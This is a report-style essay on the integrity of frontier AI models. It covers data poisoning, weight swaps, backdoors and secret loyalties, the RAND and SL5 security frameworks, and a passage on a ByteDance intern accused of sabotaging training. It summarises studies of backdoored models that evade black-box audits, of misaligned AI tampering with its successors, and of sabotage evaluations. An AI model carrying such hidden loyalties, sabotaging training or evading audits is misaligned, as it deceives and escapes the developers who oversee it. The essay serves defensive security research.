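# AI Integrity: Model Sabotage, Model Subversion and the Security of Frontier AI

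## What integrity means for an AI model

An AI system has integrity if nobody has secretly or improperly altered its weights, training data or supporting software. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. The supporting software ranges from the programs that train the model to those that serve its answers to users.

The term "integrity" comes from information security, which aims to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and a thief who copies an AI company's weights breaches it. Integrity means that data and systems stay as their owners made them, and someone who plants hidden behaviour in a model breaches it. Availability means that the system runs when people need it, and an attacker can breach it by flooding an AI data centre with junk traffic until the service stops.

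In *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that integrity needs its own agenda, mainly because it has been neglected. The report covers only frontier systems, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, and is written with the US government in mind. Outages cost companies revenue, so market incentives protect availability. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has a framework for protecting weights against theft. Banerjee and Aarne find no comparable framework for integrity that maps the threats, sets security levels and explains what developers should do.

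The first part of that claim is a little too strong, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) had already published a long taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It covers poisoning, backdoors and supply chains, along with countermeasures and their limits. However, it sets no security levels, and most of the backdoor defences it describes were designed for image classifiers, which are very different from frontier language models.

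### From raw data to a running model

Many people handle a model before anyone types a question into it. Developers start by collecting enormous amounts of text, mostly copied from public websites and code repositories. Anyone can publish there, so an outsider can change what a model learns by posting material for the developers to collect. This is the cheapest form of data poisoning. NIST describes a more targeted variant for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, where an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. If the publisher of the list also publishes cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from the content), anyone who downloads the data can detect the change.

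Next the developer filters the collected data to remove spam and anything that looks malicious. The filter is also software, so attackers can target it. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who swaps a good filter for a worse one, or who corrupts the data the filter learns from so that it lets poisoned data through later. An attacker who can only read how the filter works can still write material that it misses. A failure of confidentiality can therefore cause a failure of integrity, so the two properties are not fully separate.

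In pre-training, the first and longest stage of learning, the model learns patterns from the whole collection. Any remaining poisoned data may affect the model at this stage, but an outsider can't control whether the filter keeps the material, whether the developer selects it for the run, or whether later training removes its effect. An attacker could also tamper with the training code. NIST lists control of source code as a separate capability, including control of the random number generator and third-party libraries. One demonstration it cites, the Dropout Attack, showed how someone who manipulates the randomness in training could lower a model's accuracy on chosen categories.

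Post-training shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answers people prefer. Most of this data is private, so poisoning it generally takes an insider, who also has time to study the filters. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that companies vet this data less strictly than web data, because they expect attacks from outside. Poisoned data could also arrive by other routes. Companies buy data from vendors and learn from users' thumbs-up ratings, which a patient group could manipulate. They also train on text that other models wrote, so a compromised model might pass something on to its successors.

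When training ends, the model is a file of weights. Someone with access could edit the file directly, for instance by setting some weights to zero or adding random noise. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to notice this, because zeros are easy to spot and noise makes the model's error jump above the values logged with earlier saved copies. In a shorter essay on the same subject, Banerjee adds that companies in a hurry may never check the error against those values.

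A swap attack, in which an intruder trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it, is more worrying because it gets around every check on the training data. Regularly comparing the hash of the file in service with the hash of the approved file would catch the swap. This check doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed file to compare them with.

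The last two openings for an attacker are the system prompt and deployment. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, and an attacker can replace it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an altered prompt could contain the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour planted in the weights. At deployment, the company puts the model on its servers, or another company takes the model and adapts it. NIST warns about the second case because an attacker can offer a malicious model to the public, and researchers have found backdoors that persist after the new owner fine-tunes the model.

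### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into two kinds. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more costly to run. Their examples are poisoning that makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation, or wasteful of computing power. Model subversion embeds behaviour in a model so that the model itself serves the attacker, and they compare such a model to a sleeper agent.

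They consider sabotage the easier of the two to detect, because a developer who measures performance will see it fall. NIST likewise reports that when poisoning degrades a whole classifier, the damage usually shows up in the standard accuracy figures. Banerjee cautions that a model can get worse at real work while its benchmark scores hold steady, and that a fall in the scores doesn't show what caused it. The second problem seems more serious in practice, because training runs disappoint for many innocent reasons, and a team that sees a bad score will look for a bug long before it suspects an attack.

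Subversion comes in three kinds, which differ in how hard they are to find. The crudest is systematic ideological bias. A model with this bias might, for example, favour the Chinese Communist Party on every topic that touches it. Banerjee and Aarne rate this kind the least worrying because an evaluator can expose it by asking many political questions. Finding a bias does not prove that anyone planted it, however, and removing it is harder than finding it. Developers struggle to trace it to particular documents among trillions of words, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

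A basic backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger might be an ordinary phrase, a random string, or a set of clues, such as signs that a piece of code belongs to the US government. The behaviour might be writing insecure code or dropping the model's safety rules. Since the behaviour doesn't appear without the trigger, the model can pass tests that don't include the trigger.

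Banerjee explains that concealing a backdoor in this way limits the damage it can do. A backdoor that fired in every American codebase would do great damage, but he thinks someone would quite plausibly stumble on it before release. One that fired only on an obscure variable name would be easier to hide, but would affect only code that contained the name. An attacker could plant the name in systems he had already broken into. He would then need a second break-in for every target, which gives defenders a second chance to notice the attack.

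Banerjee and Aarne call the third kind a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for the attacker across all sorts of situations, without needing a trigger. They rank it as the most severe threat in the long run because scheming is so hard to detect. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for it, but expected that to change in the near future. On their account, the attacker may use the same method as for a backdoor, and the result could depend on the model's capability. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude automatic response could lead a stronger model to act strategically.

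*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* draws a more useful distinction, based on what the attacker fixes in advance. A backdoor fixes a specific behaviour, whereas a secret loyalty fixes only the goal of advancing the interests of a certain person or body (the principal). The model then works out which actions would help. Defenders who find one bad output can therefore predict much less about the next one than they could with a backdoor.

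### Why a model is harder to inspect than a program

A programmer who adds malicious code to ordinary software leaves lines that a colleague can read and a tool can compare with an earlier version. Training a model instead adjusts billions of numbers in response to examples, and what the model does with a given input depends on a great many of them at once, so there is no equivalent line to inspect. The poisoned example that caused the behaviour may no longer exist by the time the model misbehaves.

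As a result, some familiar tools are much less useful. A hash can show that a model file hasn't changed since someone approved it, but not whether the model was already poisoned by then. Banerjee and Aarne note that training runs don't repeat exactly, so if an auditor retrains the model from the recorded data and gets a different result, the mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering.

That leaves questioning the model, and Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well this works in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage extreme and harmful acts that would favour one politician, but only with users whose views already leaned that way. With everyone else, the model was to behave as a normal assistant. The behaviour appeared about 70 per cent of the time in conversations meant to trigger it, and at most 1 per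 cent of the time when the conversation concerned a different politician.

They then tried five ways of getting the model to reveal the secret through conversation alone, from asking directly to writing the start of its answer. When the auditor's prompts did not name the politician, every technique scored zero on every model, even if the prompts drew on knowledge of the kind of user that triggered the behaviour. Naming the politician raised the highest score, across all techniques and models, to 17 per cent. Each figure rests on only thirty responses, and the models are small by frontier standards, so the exact percentages don't mean much, though the consistent zeros are harder to dismiss.

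Banerjee and Aarne say that examining a model's weights often reveals backdoors that outside testing misses. But detection has a theoretical limit. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern in the data without some assumption about the attack. For example, a model that writes formally when given a legal citation and one that writes bad code when given an odd string have both learned to respond to a cue, and the second has a backdoor only because of what people think the model is for.

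As a workaround, Banerjee suggests feeding the entire training dataset back through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, since the data must contain any ordinary trigger. The developer would need a guarantee that nobody had altered the stored data since the training run, a great deal of computing power, and some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. Even then, the method would probably miss what researchers call inductive backdoors, where the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from harmless-looking examples, and neither appears in the data.

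### Who would do it

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker. Their likelihoods are judgements in words, with no probabilities behind them.

| Attacker | Motive | Access | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Geopolitical rivalry, intelligence, military advantage | Network intrusion, recruited insiders, suppliers, deception of staff | Most likely of the four |
| Insiders | Ideology, recruitment by a foreign service, personal grievance; for executives, power | Legitimate access to training systems and data | Moderately likely |
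| Misaligned AI systems | Goals that arose in training against the developer's intentions | Direct, where a company uses the system in its own development work | None given |
| Terrorist organisations | A political cause, damage to US military systems | Public datasets | Moderately likely to try, less likely than a state to succeed |

States rank first because they have the money, the skill and a record of attacking nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. Fear of retaliation restrains them, and so does their limited stock of zero-days (software flaws the defenders don't yet know about), which they may not want to use up on a minor target. The ranking is relative, not a forecast of imminent attack. The same paper says that sabotage in particular was unlikely at the level of AI capability it considered, but would become plausible once weapons programmes depended on AI.

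An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a developer's systems, from an intern to the chief executive. Junior engineers work directly with the data and the weights, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's decisions. Executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need, and influence the review that would question it. The legal deterrent in the United States is also patchy. The Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court test of that law against an employee who subverts a model through authorized access.

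Unlike the others in the list, a misaligned AI system is both a possible attacker and the kind of system under attack. A model with its own goals might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. Companies already use models to write code and want to use them to automate AI research, so the opportunity exists. "AI Integrity" expresses doubt that models of the time had the ability.

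*AI Integrity* leaves out criminals who want money because stealing the weights or running a ransomware scheme pays better for less work. It does consider one way they could profit from tampering with a model. If investment firms relied on language models, an attacker could bias a model in favour of certain shares, buy those shares early and wait for the price to rise. But the attacker couldn't predict how much the model would affect actual trades, would have to time the purchases around that effect, and would risk attracting regulators' attention.

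This seems right for now, but the argument depends on prices, which change. The argument gets weaker as people move more money on a model's advice. Although Banerjee and Aarne rank criminals low as a threat, the security standard they propose later in their report still starts with defences against cybercrime syndicates.

### Cases on the border

A combat drone might work normally until its camera picks up a certain marking, then malfunction or hold its fire. Banerjee and Aarne list this among basic backdoors, but it also fits their definition of sabotage because the drone's owner loses a capability.

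The effect of an attack is a poor guide to whether it is sabotage or subversion, because failure is sometimes the service an attacker wants. The owner of a drone that misses everything will find out on the firing range. This drone does well on the range but fails against the people who painted the marking, and it counts as a backdoor because its failure depends on that marking. But such a condition can't separate subversion from sabotage in general, since a model with a constant political slant has no trigger and still counts as subverted.

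The classification depends on whether the attack has a beneficiary in the narrow sense of someone who gains from particular things the model does, or fails to do, at the moment when they matter. Subversion has one. An attacker who merely wrecks a rival's training run also hopes to gain, but the gain comes from leaving the victim with a worse tool, and the attacker hardly cares what the tool then does. The drone's attacker needs it to spare this vehicle and hit the others, because otherwise no army would keep it in service. The drone is therefore a case of subversion by means of a backdoor, and the lost capability matters mainly for how anyone would notice the attack.

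This doesn't settle every case. Suppose someone poisons a model so that it is bad at cryptography and good at everything else. If the model lacks the skill, that is a narrow kind of sabotage. If it has the skill but withholds it whenever cryptography comes up, it is behaving like the drone. A benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

NIST classifies attacks differently. It treats poisoning that degrades a model as an attack on availability, because users lose a service they could rely on. Only output that matches the attacker's objective violates integrity, so model sabotage isn't an integrity attack under this scheme. The scheme also includes attacks that leave the model unchanged, such as instructions in a web page that hijack an AI agent when it reads them, or a stream of queries that increases a model's energy use and delays. Banerjee and Aarne start from whether somebody changed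 the system. That is the better starting point for anyone guarding a development process, because a hash, a log or a data audit could detect a change.

AI Integrity defines a breach to cover changes that are secret or unauthorised, so an authorised change can still be a breach if it is secret. For example, a chief executive who orders engineers to give a model a hidden preference for his own interests may well have the authority to do so under company rules, but the secrecy makes the change a breach. A company that openly publishes the political line its model follows has not breached integrity in this sense, even if customers dislike that line.

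Their definition of secret loyalty, on the other hand, is too narrow because it excludes any model that needs a trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) requires only that a model's conduct advance a specific principal's interests without disclosure. Its accompanying summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused this on purpose, which rules out unintended biases. The summary then places each case on two scales. One is how widely the loyalty activates, from a single password to judgement of every conversation. The other is how freely the model acts, from one prescribed act to whatever would help the principal.

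Lamerton and Roger likewise see a spectrum from fixed-trigger backdoors to broad loyalties, and place their own experiment in between. A model whose loyalty is activated by a password is no less loyal once someone has typed it. From here on, "secret loyalty" therefore means any concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, with or without a trigger.

"Sabotage" causes a different confusion. In much writing on AI safety it means harm done by an AI system, but Banerjee and Aarne use it for harm done to a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside AI companies and checked the transcripts for sabotage by the models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding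 assistants, and found no confirmed instances. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word for current Claude models undermining the development of later ones, for example by putting bugs into code or designing flawed experiments.

Both senses of "model sabotage" can apply to a single event. If a model ruined its successor's training, it would be a saboteur and the successor would be the victim of model sabotage. If it instead passed its own goals on to the successor, that would be subversion by an AI system. In this report, "model sabotage" always means an attack that makes a model worse, whoever carries it out. An AI system that acts as the saboteur is identified as one.

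## Protecting model weights from theft: the RAND framework and what it leaves open

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives companies a public plan for protecting their models from theft. It covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of a frontier model's weights, and leaves out tampering and the secrecy of training data and source code.

RAND's researchers focused on protecting the weights because they are so expensive to produce. By the estimates they cite, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who gets the weights avoids nearly all of the training cost and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. The weights are also easier to guard than some other secrets because they take up terabytes, whereas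 an engineer could memorize the model's architecture (its structure before training begins).

The researchers interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion), including security staff from frontier companies and national security officials. They used the interviews and published cases to compile 38 ways of reaching the weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, getting an agent hired, and reading a computer's secrets from its electromagnetic emissions. An attack need not be expensive, since a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

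The RAND report sorts attackers into five classes by resources, where each class can do everything the weaker classes can. For each class and each of 38 attack routes, experts estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. These scores helped decide the security level at which each defence belongs. A defence against a given route is introduced at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. Eight of the routes are probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but open to states, so a company that plans only for criminals may have no defence against them.

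The scores are rough averages of opinion about what was feasible in 2024, and RAND expected some of them to change. The assumption that attackers' skill depends on their funding already looks doubtful. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a benchmark that measures how well an AI agent finds and exploits security flaws by itself. If small groups can rent that kind of skill, defences that would have stopped them in 2024 may not stop them now.

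### The five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop in most cases | Some measures that enter at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, encrypted weights where possible |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies, external security reviews |
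| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive operations, an insider threat programme, interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers |

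Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL3 the company has to assume that the attacker may already work there or be posing as someone who does. It therefore gives fewer people access to the weights, and those who keep it work through software that makes copying difficult.

From SL4 upwards, defenders build the most critical protections into hardware rather than relying on software. One example is confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

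The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed increasingly about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND presents its benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard.

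### From RAND's levels to the SL5 standard

Developers have since made weight security a regular part of their safety policies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and includes it among the elements they share. METR defines weight security as measures to prevent unauthorised actors from getting access to the weights. This definition doesn't cover an attacker who never accesses the weights but posts poisoned text where the company will collect it for training.

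It is hard to say which security level companies have reached. The blog essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, but one blog's estimate is weak evidence. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of RAND's authors, proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the top level.

The most detailed work on that level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out the Task Force's first draft in March. The Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Its 43 controls build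 on NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

Under the draft, the company's most sensitive development network has no connection to the outside world. This is more practical than it sounds, because the draft is mainly intended for a company whose best model is valuable for the research it does internally, so the model doesn't need to serve customers over the internet. The weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves" within that network. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed.

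Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who gets past every other safeguard still can't take the weights out in a reasonable time. Thiergart and colleagues let each company set the limit. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about 230 days to copy out. The limit also means that the company has to move larger transfers on encrypted drives, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

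The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated its web edition on 4 June, and the standard was still at version 0.1.

### How much integrity the two documents cover

RAND acknowledges that protecting a model's integrity is important but puts it out of scope. It left data poisoning off its list of attack routes because an attacker is unlikely to use it as a step towards stealing weights. Some of its recommended measures would protect integrity anyway. At SL3, the company frequently compares its systems with an approved configuration, which could reveal altered software. At SL4, it uses only software with a strong record of how it was built. But these checks wouldn't show that poisoned data had taught the model something harmful.

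Thiergart and colleagues cover far more. They make integrity an objective alongside confidentiality and availability, and they list poisoning and backdoors among the threats. In their scheme, all outside data has to wait in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review at least a sample of what the screening holds back. The company also records which version of the detector checked which data, so that it can repeat the check when detectors improve. Critical operations on the weights need two people's approval.

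The weak point is the screening for poisoned data. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that a solution will require research breakthroughs that may not come. A company could follow the draft exactly and still fail to catch well-made poisoned data. The draft also has no measures specific to misaligned AI and does not require anyone to examine a finished model for backdoors. Later versions may add these, since this one covers only work with long lead times.

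Banerjee and Aarne's claim that integrity has no framework comparable to RAND's therefore needs correcting to account for the SL5 draft as well as NIST's taxonomy. The draft maps some of the threats and tells developers what to do about them. However, it covers only the highest level, so it offers no intermediate steps to a company that is years away from an isolated network. There is still no graded set of integrity measures that runs from data collection to the deployed model and begins at a level companies could reach soon.

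### How tampering differs from theft

The limit on outgoing data works against theft only because model weights are enormous. It does not stop tampering, which requires a change to enter the company, and that change can be small. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents, which they put at about 287,000 tokens or roughly a megabyte of text, were enough to plant a backdoor. Tampering is especially hard to block when those documents arrive among trillions of words of training data that the company wants.

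Most integrity attacks would begin with an intrusion, a stolen password or a cooperative insider, but an attacker who poisons public data may not need any of these. A company could meet every one of RAND's benchmarks and still train its model on poisoned web pages.

A tampered model also does its damage while its owner and the owner's customers use it, with whatever access they have given it, whereas a thief has to run a stolen model himself and find a use for it. Banerjee illustrates this with a fictional attack set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives poison a coding agent and American banks and government agencies then install its faulty code themselves. The developer finds out nine months later, when nobody can tell the safe code from the faulty code. Testers might catch a backdoor that active, but a less active one would spread the same way, because victims would still install the faulty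 code themselves.

Tampering is less serious than theft in one respect. A developer who discovers tampering can in principle return to a clean version of the model if they know when the change was made, whereas nobody can recall a stolen copy. But if the tampering happened during pre-training and later training can't remove it, the developer may have to start the whole run again, which Banerjee and Aarne expect would be financially catastrophic.

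The change may also have reached other models by then, through text that the compromised model wrote for their training. Banerjee describes an experiment on subliminal learning in which a model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared only when both models had the same base model. This is some reassurance that the change won't pass through many generations of models, since a new model trained from scratch has a different base. A different base wouldn't help, though, if the older model wrote openly poisoned text and the filters missed it.

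The clearest case for treating integrity separately is a model whose developer publishes the weights. RAND reasonably excludes such models, because there is no point in protecting weights from theft when anybody can download them. But integrity matters at least as much after publication. People who download the model need to know that they have the file the developer released, and that nobody tampered with it before the release.

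### Where the defences overlap

Most defenses against weight theft also hinder tampering. RAND lists 38 attack routes, most of which involve breaking into a system or getting an insider to help, and an intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to change them. There are exceptions, such as imitating a model by collecting its answers, which leaves the original untouched. In general, though, a company that vets its staff, logs access and fixes software flaws protects against both theft and tampering for the same money.

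RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and the insider programme that enters at SL3 would work equally well against an employee who wanted to poison a dataset. Banerjee and Aarne ask for several people to approve each change to the training data and each release of a model, and RAND's framework includes the same arrangement for sensitive operations on the weights. A company needs to apply it in both places, because an engineer who can edit a dataset may have no access to the weights, and strict limits on reading the weights would not stop that engineer from tampering with the data.

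Stealing a model's weights can also help an attacker tamper with it. In a swap attack, the substitute has to behave like the original or people will notice. An attacker without the original would need to train a model of similar quality, perhaps at a cost of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. An attacker with stolen weights can train a hidden behaviour into a copy of the real model, and then needs only a way to replace the original with it. They can also test on the copy whether the effect of poisoned data survives further training. The stolen weights would give them the matching base model that subliminal learning depends on. Banerjee gives no real case of a swap attack, so this is reasoning about what a theft would make possible. It does suggest that a company worried about tampering by states should take theft seriously too.

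Protecting a model's integrity can also help protect its weights from theft. Thiergart and colleagues expect models to do critical security work and warn that malicious content in a model's inputs could lead to the theft of the weights. For example, a model with a backdoor might approve a flaw in the software that guards them.

### Where the aims conflict

The two aims conflict most directly over copies. Banerjee and Aarne want auditors to examine a model's weights at every saved version. They would also like a snapshot of the model and the data used at each training step, but concede that nobody yet has a practical way to store that much. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as one of its 38 routes, and warns that a single such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. If a company gives its weights to an outside auditor, tampering becomes easier to find later, but thieves have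 another place to steal the weights from.

The obvious compromise is to bring the auditors to the weights, which the SL5 draft allows by placing research on a model's internal workings inside the Weight Enclaves. But the draft also bans interactive coding there and requires every program to pass testing and be signed before it runs. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has to choose each test based on earlier results, so waiting for approval each time could make the search very slow. The company could also leave fewer copies to steal by keeping only hashes of most snapshots, but auditors couldn't then search the deleted snapshots for backdoors.

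Secrecy among staff creates a similar problem. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters among separate teams, so that no ordinary insider understands the whole system well enough to get around it. They admit that this concentrates power in the few people who do understand it. The same objection applies to limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people, which reduces the number who could steal the model but also the number who could notice if the chief executive had someone alter it.

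### Integrity within a common standard

Banerjee and Aarne, who argue for an integrity agenda, propose that NIST and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a single set of voluntary standards for both confidentiality and integrity, so that companies don't face several competing frameworks. Their three levels of integrity protection correspond to RAND's top three security levels.

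| Proposed level | RAND equivalent | Attackers | Attackers' team | Attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SL3 | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 experienced professionals | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | SL4 | Foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | About 100 people for about a year | Up to $10 million |
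| 3 | SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people over several years | About $1 billion |

The figures describe what an attacker might spend, not what the defence would cost. NIST would begin with level 1 and leave level 3 until the necessary technology exists. The standards would cover the origin of training data, records of each model version, and proof that the model and system prompt in use are the approved ones.

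RAND's scale works well for break-ins, where money buys time and expertise. It works less well for poisoned public data, because posting text costs almost nothing, and worst for executives. A chief executive acting alone ranks at the bottom because he has a team of one and may need no budget, yet he may be able to order a change that a thousand foreign spies would struggle to make. RAND could rank attackers in a single order because each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. That stops being true when an attacker has the authority to approve his own change. An integrity standard would have to grade attackers by the access they already have as well as by their resources.

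Integrity therefore needs its own research and testing. Even if nobody ever stole another model, developers would still not know how to recognise poisoned training data that looks harmless, or how to find hidden behaviour in a finished set of weights. Tests also need a different criterion for success, because a team hired to test for tampering succeeds if its change reaches the released model unnoticed, rather than if it gets a copy of the weights out.

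The argument doesn't justify a separate security department or rulebook, because the same people would run the access controls and vet the staff in either case. With two standards, whoever decides how many copies of the weights to keep and who may examine them could also receive incompatible instructions.

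## The ByteDance intern: sabotage from inside a training team

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. It later sued him. He worked alongside the people whose work he is accused of disrupting, so he would not have needed to break into the company or post poisoned text on the web.

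### What ByteDance said and what others claimed

On Friday 18 October, a rumour spread through groups on WeChat, China's main messaging service, that an intern had put destructive code into a leading company's model training. ByteDance responded the next day. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company said it had ended the internship in August and that the intern belonged to its commercialisation technology team, which develops advertising technology. ByteDance also said the episode had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

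In an internal disciplinary notice on 5 November, ByteDance accused the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. The company said this had disrupted a research project and wasted a lot of resources, and it reported him to his university and two industry bodies. Beijing's Haidian District People's Court accepted the lawsuit on 25 November, which means only that it agreed to hear the case. ByteDance wanted 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), a further 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, as Xu (2024) reported in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*.

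Tian's response is known mostly at second hand. In *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, Chen cites a Chinese newspaper that quoted an unnamed company source as saying Tian had repeatedly denied wrongdoing. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, give the company's reason for suing as his refusal to acknowledge the gravity of his actions. This differs from denying wrongdoing, since someone can admit an act and dispute how serious it was. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether the court has ruled or the two sides have settled, so the claims against Tian remain accusations.

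While the suit was pending, a paper on image generation with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* reports that his department at ByteDance had published the paper with Peking University. The award shows that he was an accomplished researcher, though it has no bearing on whether he tampered with anything. Given his ability, his interest in the training code would have seemed natural to everyone around him.

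The best-known details about the method come from a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, relayed in *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (Wu, 2024). According to the report, the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, to insert destructive code into models the team shared. Training became unstable and the results fell short of expectations, but ByteDance's machine learning engineers couldn't work out why. The method is technically plausible, because some file formats for saved models can run code when someone opens the file. ByteDance has alleged code tampering in general terms but has not publicly confirmed this account.

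The rumours about losses have even less support. Social media posts said that the attack had disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 Nvidia H100 training chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called both claims exaggerated. Even so, Fortune ran *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) under a headline that stated $10 million in damages as fact.

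The $1.1 million ByteDance sought in its lawsuit is a better guide, at least to what the company thinks it can claim. It is about a tenth of the figure in Fortune's headline. Legal experts cited in TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) suggested that the sum matches the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. But it doesn't show how many chips were involved. At $3 an hour per H100, $1.1 million would pay for 8,000 of them for less than two days.

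Accounts also differ about the target. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), a Reuters story, describes an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models, whereas ByteDance described an attack on a single research project. The company had an obvious reason to play down the incident, but nobody has produced evidence that the attack reached Doubao, its chatbot already on the market.

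### What a saboteur can change, and what it leaves behind

Developers follow a training run mainly through its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss should fall quickly at first and then more slowly. Developers also periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and record its loss on a fixed set of text. Sabotage can disturb these records in ways that depend on what the saboteur changes.

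| What changes | Likely effect | Trace | Ordinary fault that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns less, or learns things that are wrong | Lower benchmark scores, higher loss on clean text | Duplicated documents, formatting errors, a poor mix of sources |
| Weights | The model suddenly gets worse | Loss that no longer matches the value saved with the checkpoint | A damaged file, or a file loaded with the wrong settings |
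| Training code | Runs crash, stall or teach the model badly | Failed runs, wasted computing time, an unstable loss curve | Hardware failures and programming mistakes |

Damage from degraded training data may not show in the loss curve, because a model can learn to predict bad text as readily as good text. To detect it, the developer has to measure the loss on clean text kept out of training or wait for benchmark scores. If the developer runs benchmarks only at the end of training, it will already have paid for the whole run.

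Altered weights are easier to confirm. An engineer loads the checkpoint, measures its loss on the same text as before and compares the result with the logged value. The two should be almost identical, since the model has learned nothing in between. Banerjee and Aarne rely on this check to catch crude changes to the weights. It is less conclusive if someone changes the weights in the middle of a run, because the engineer sees only a jump in the loss curve, which a bad batch of data could also cause.

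Faults in training code may do damage without reaching a finished model. A job that crashes every night wastes computing time even if engineers restart it from a good checkpoint each morning. Comparing the code that ran with the approved version should reveal changes to the team's own programs. But if Jiemian's account is right, the destructive code arrived inside shared models, so reviewing only those programs might have missed it.

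### Why a bad result does not identify a saboteur

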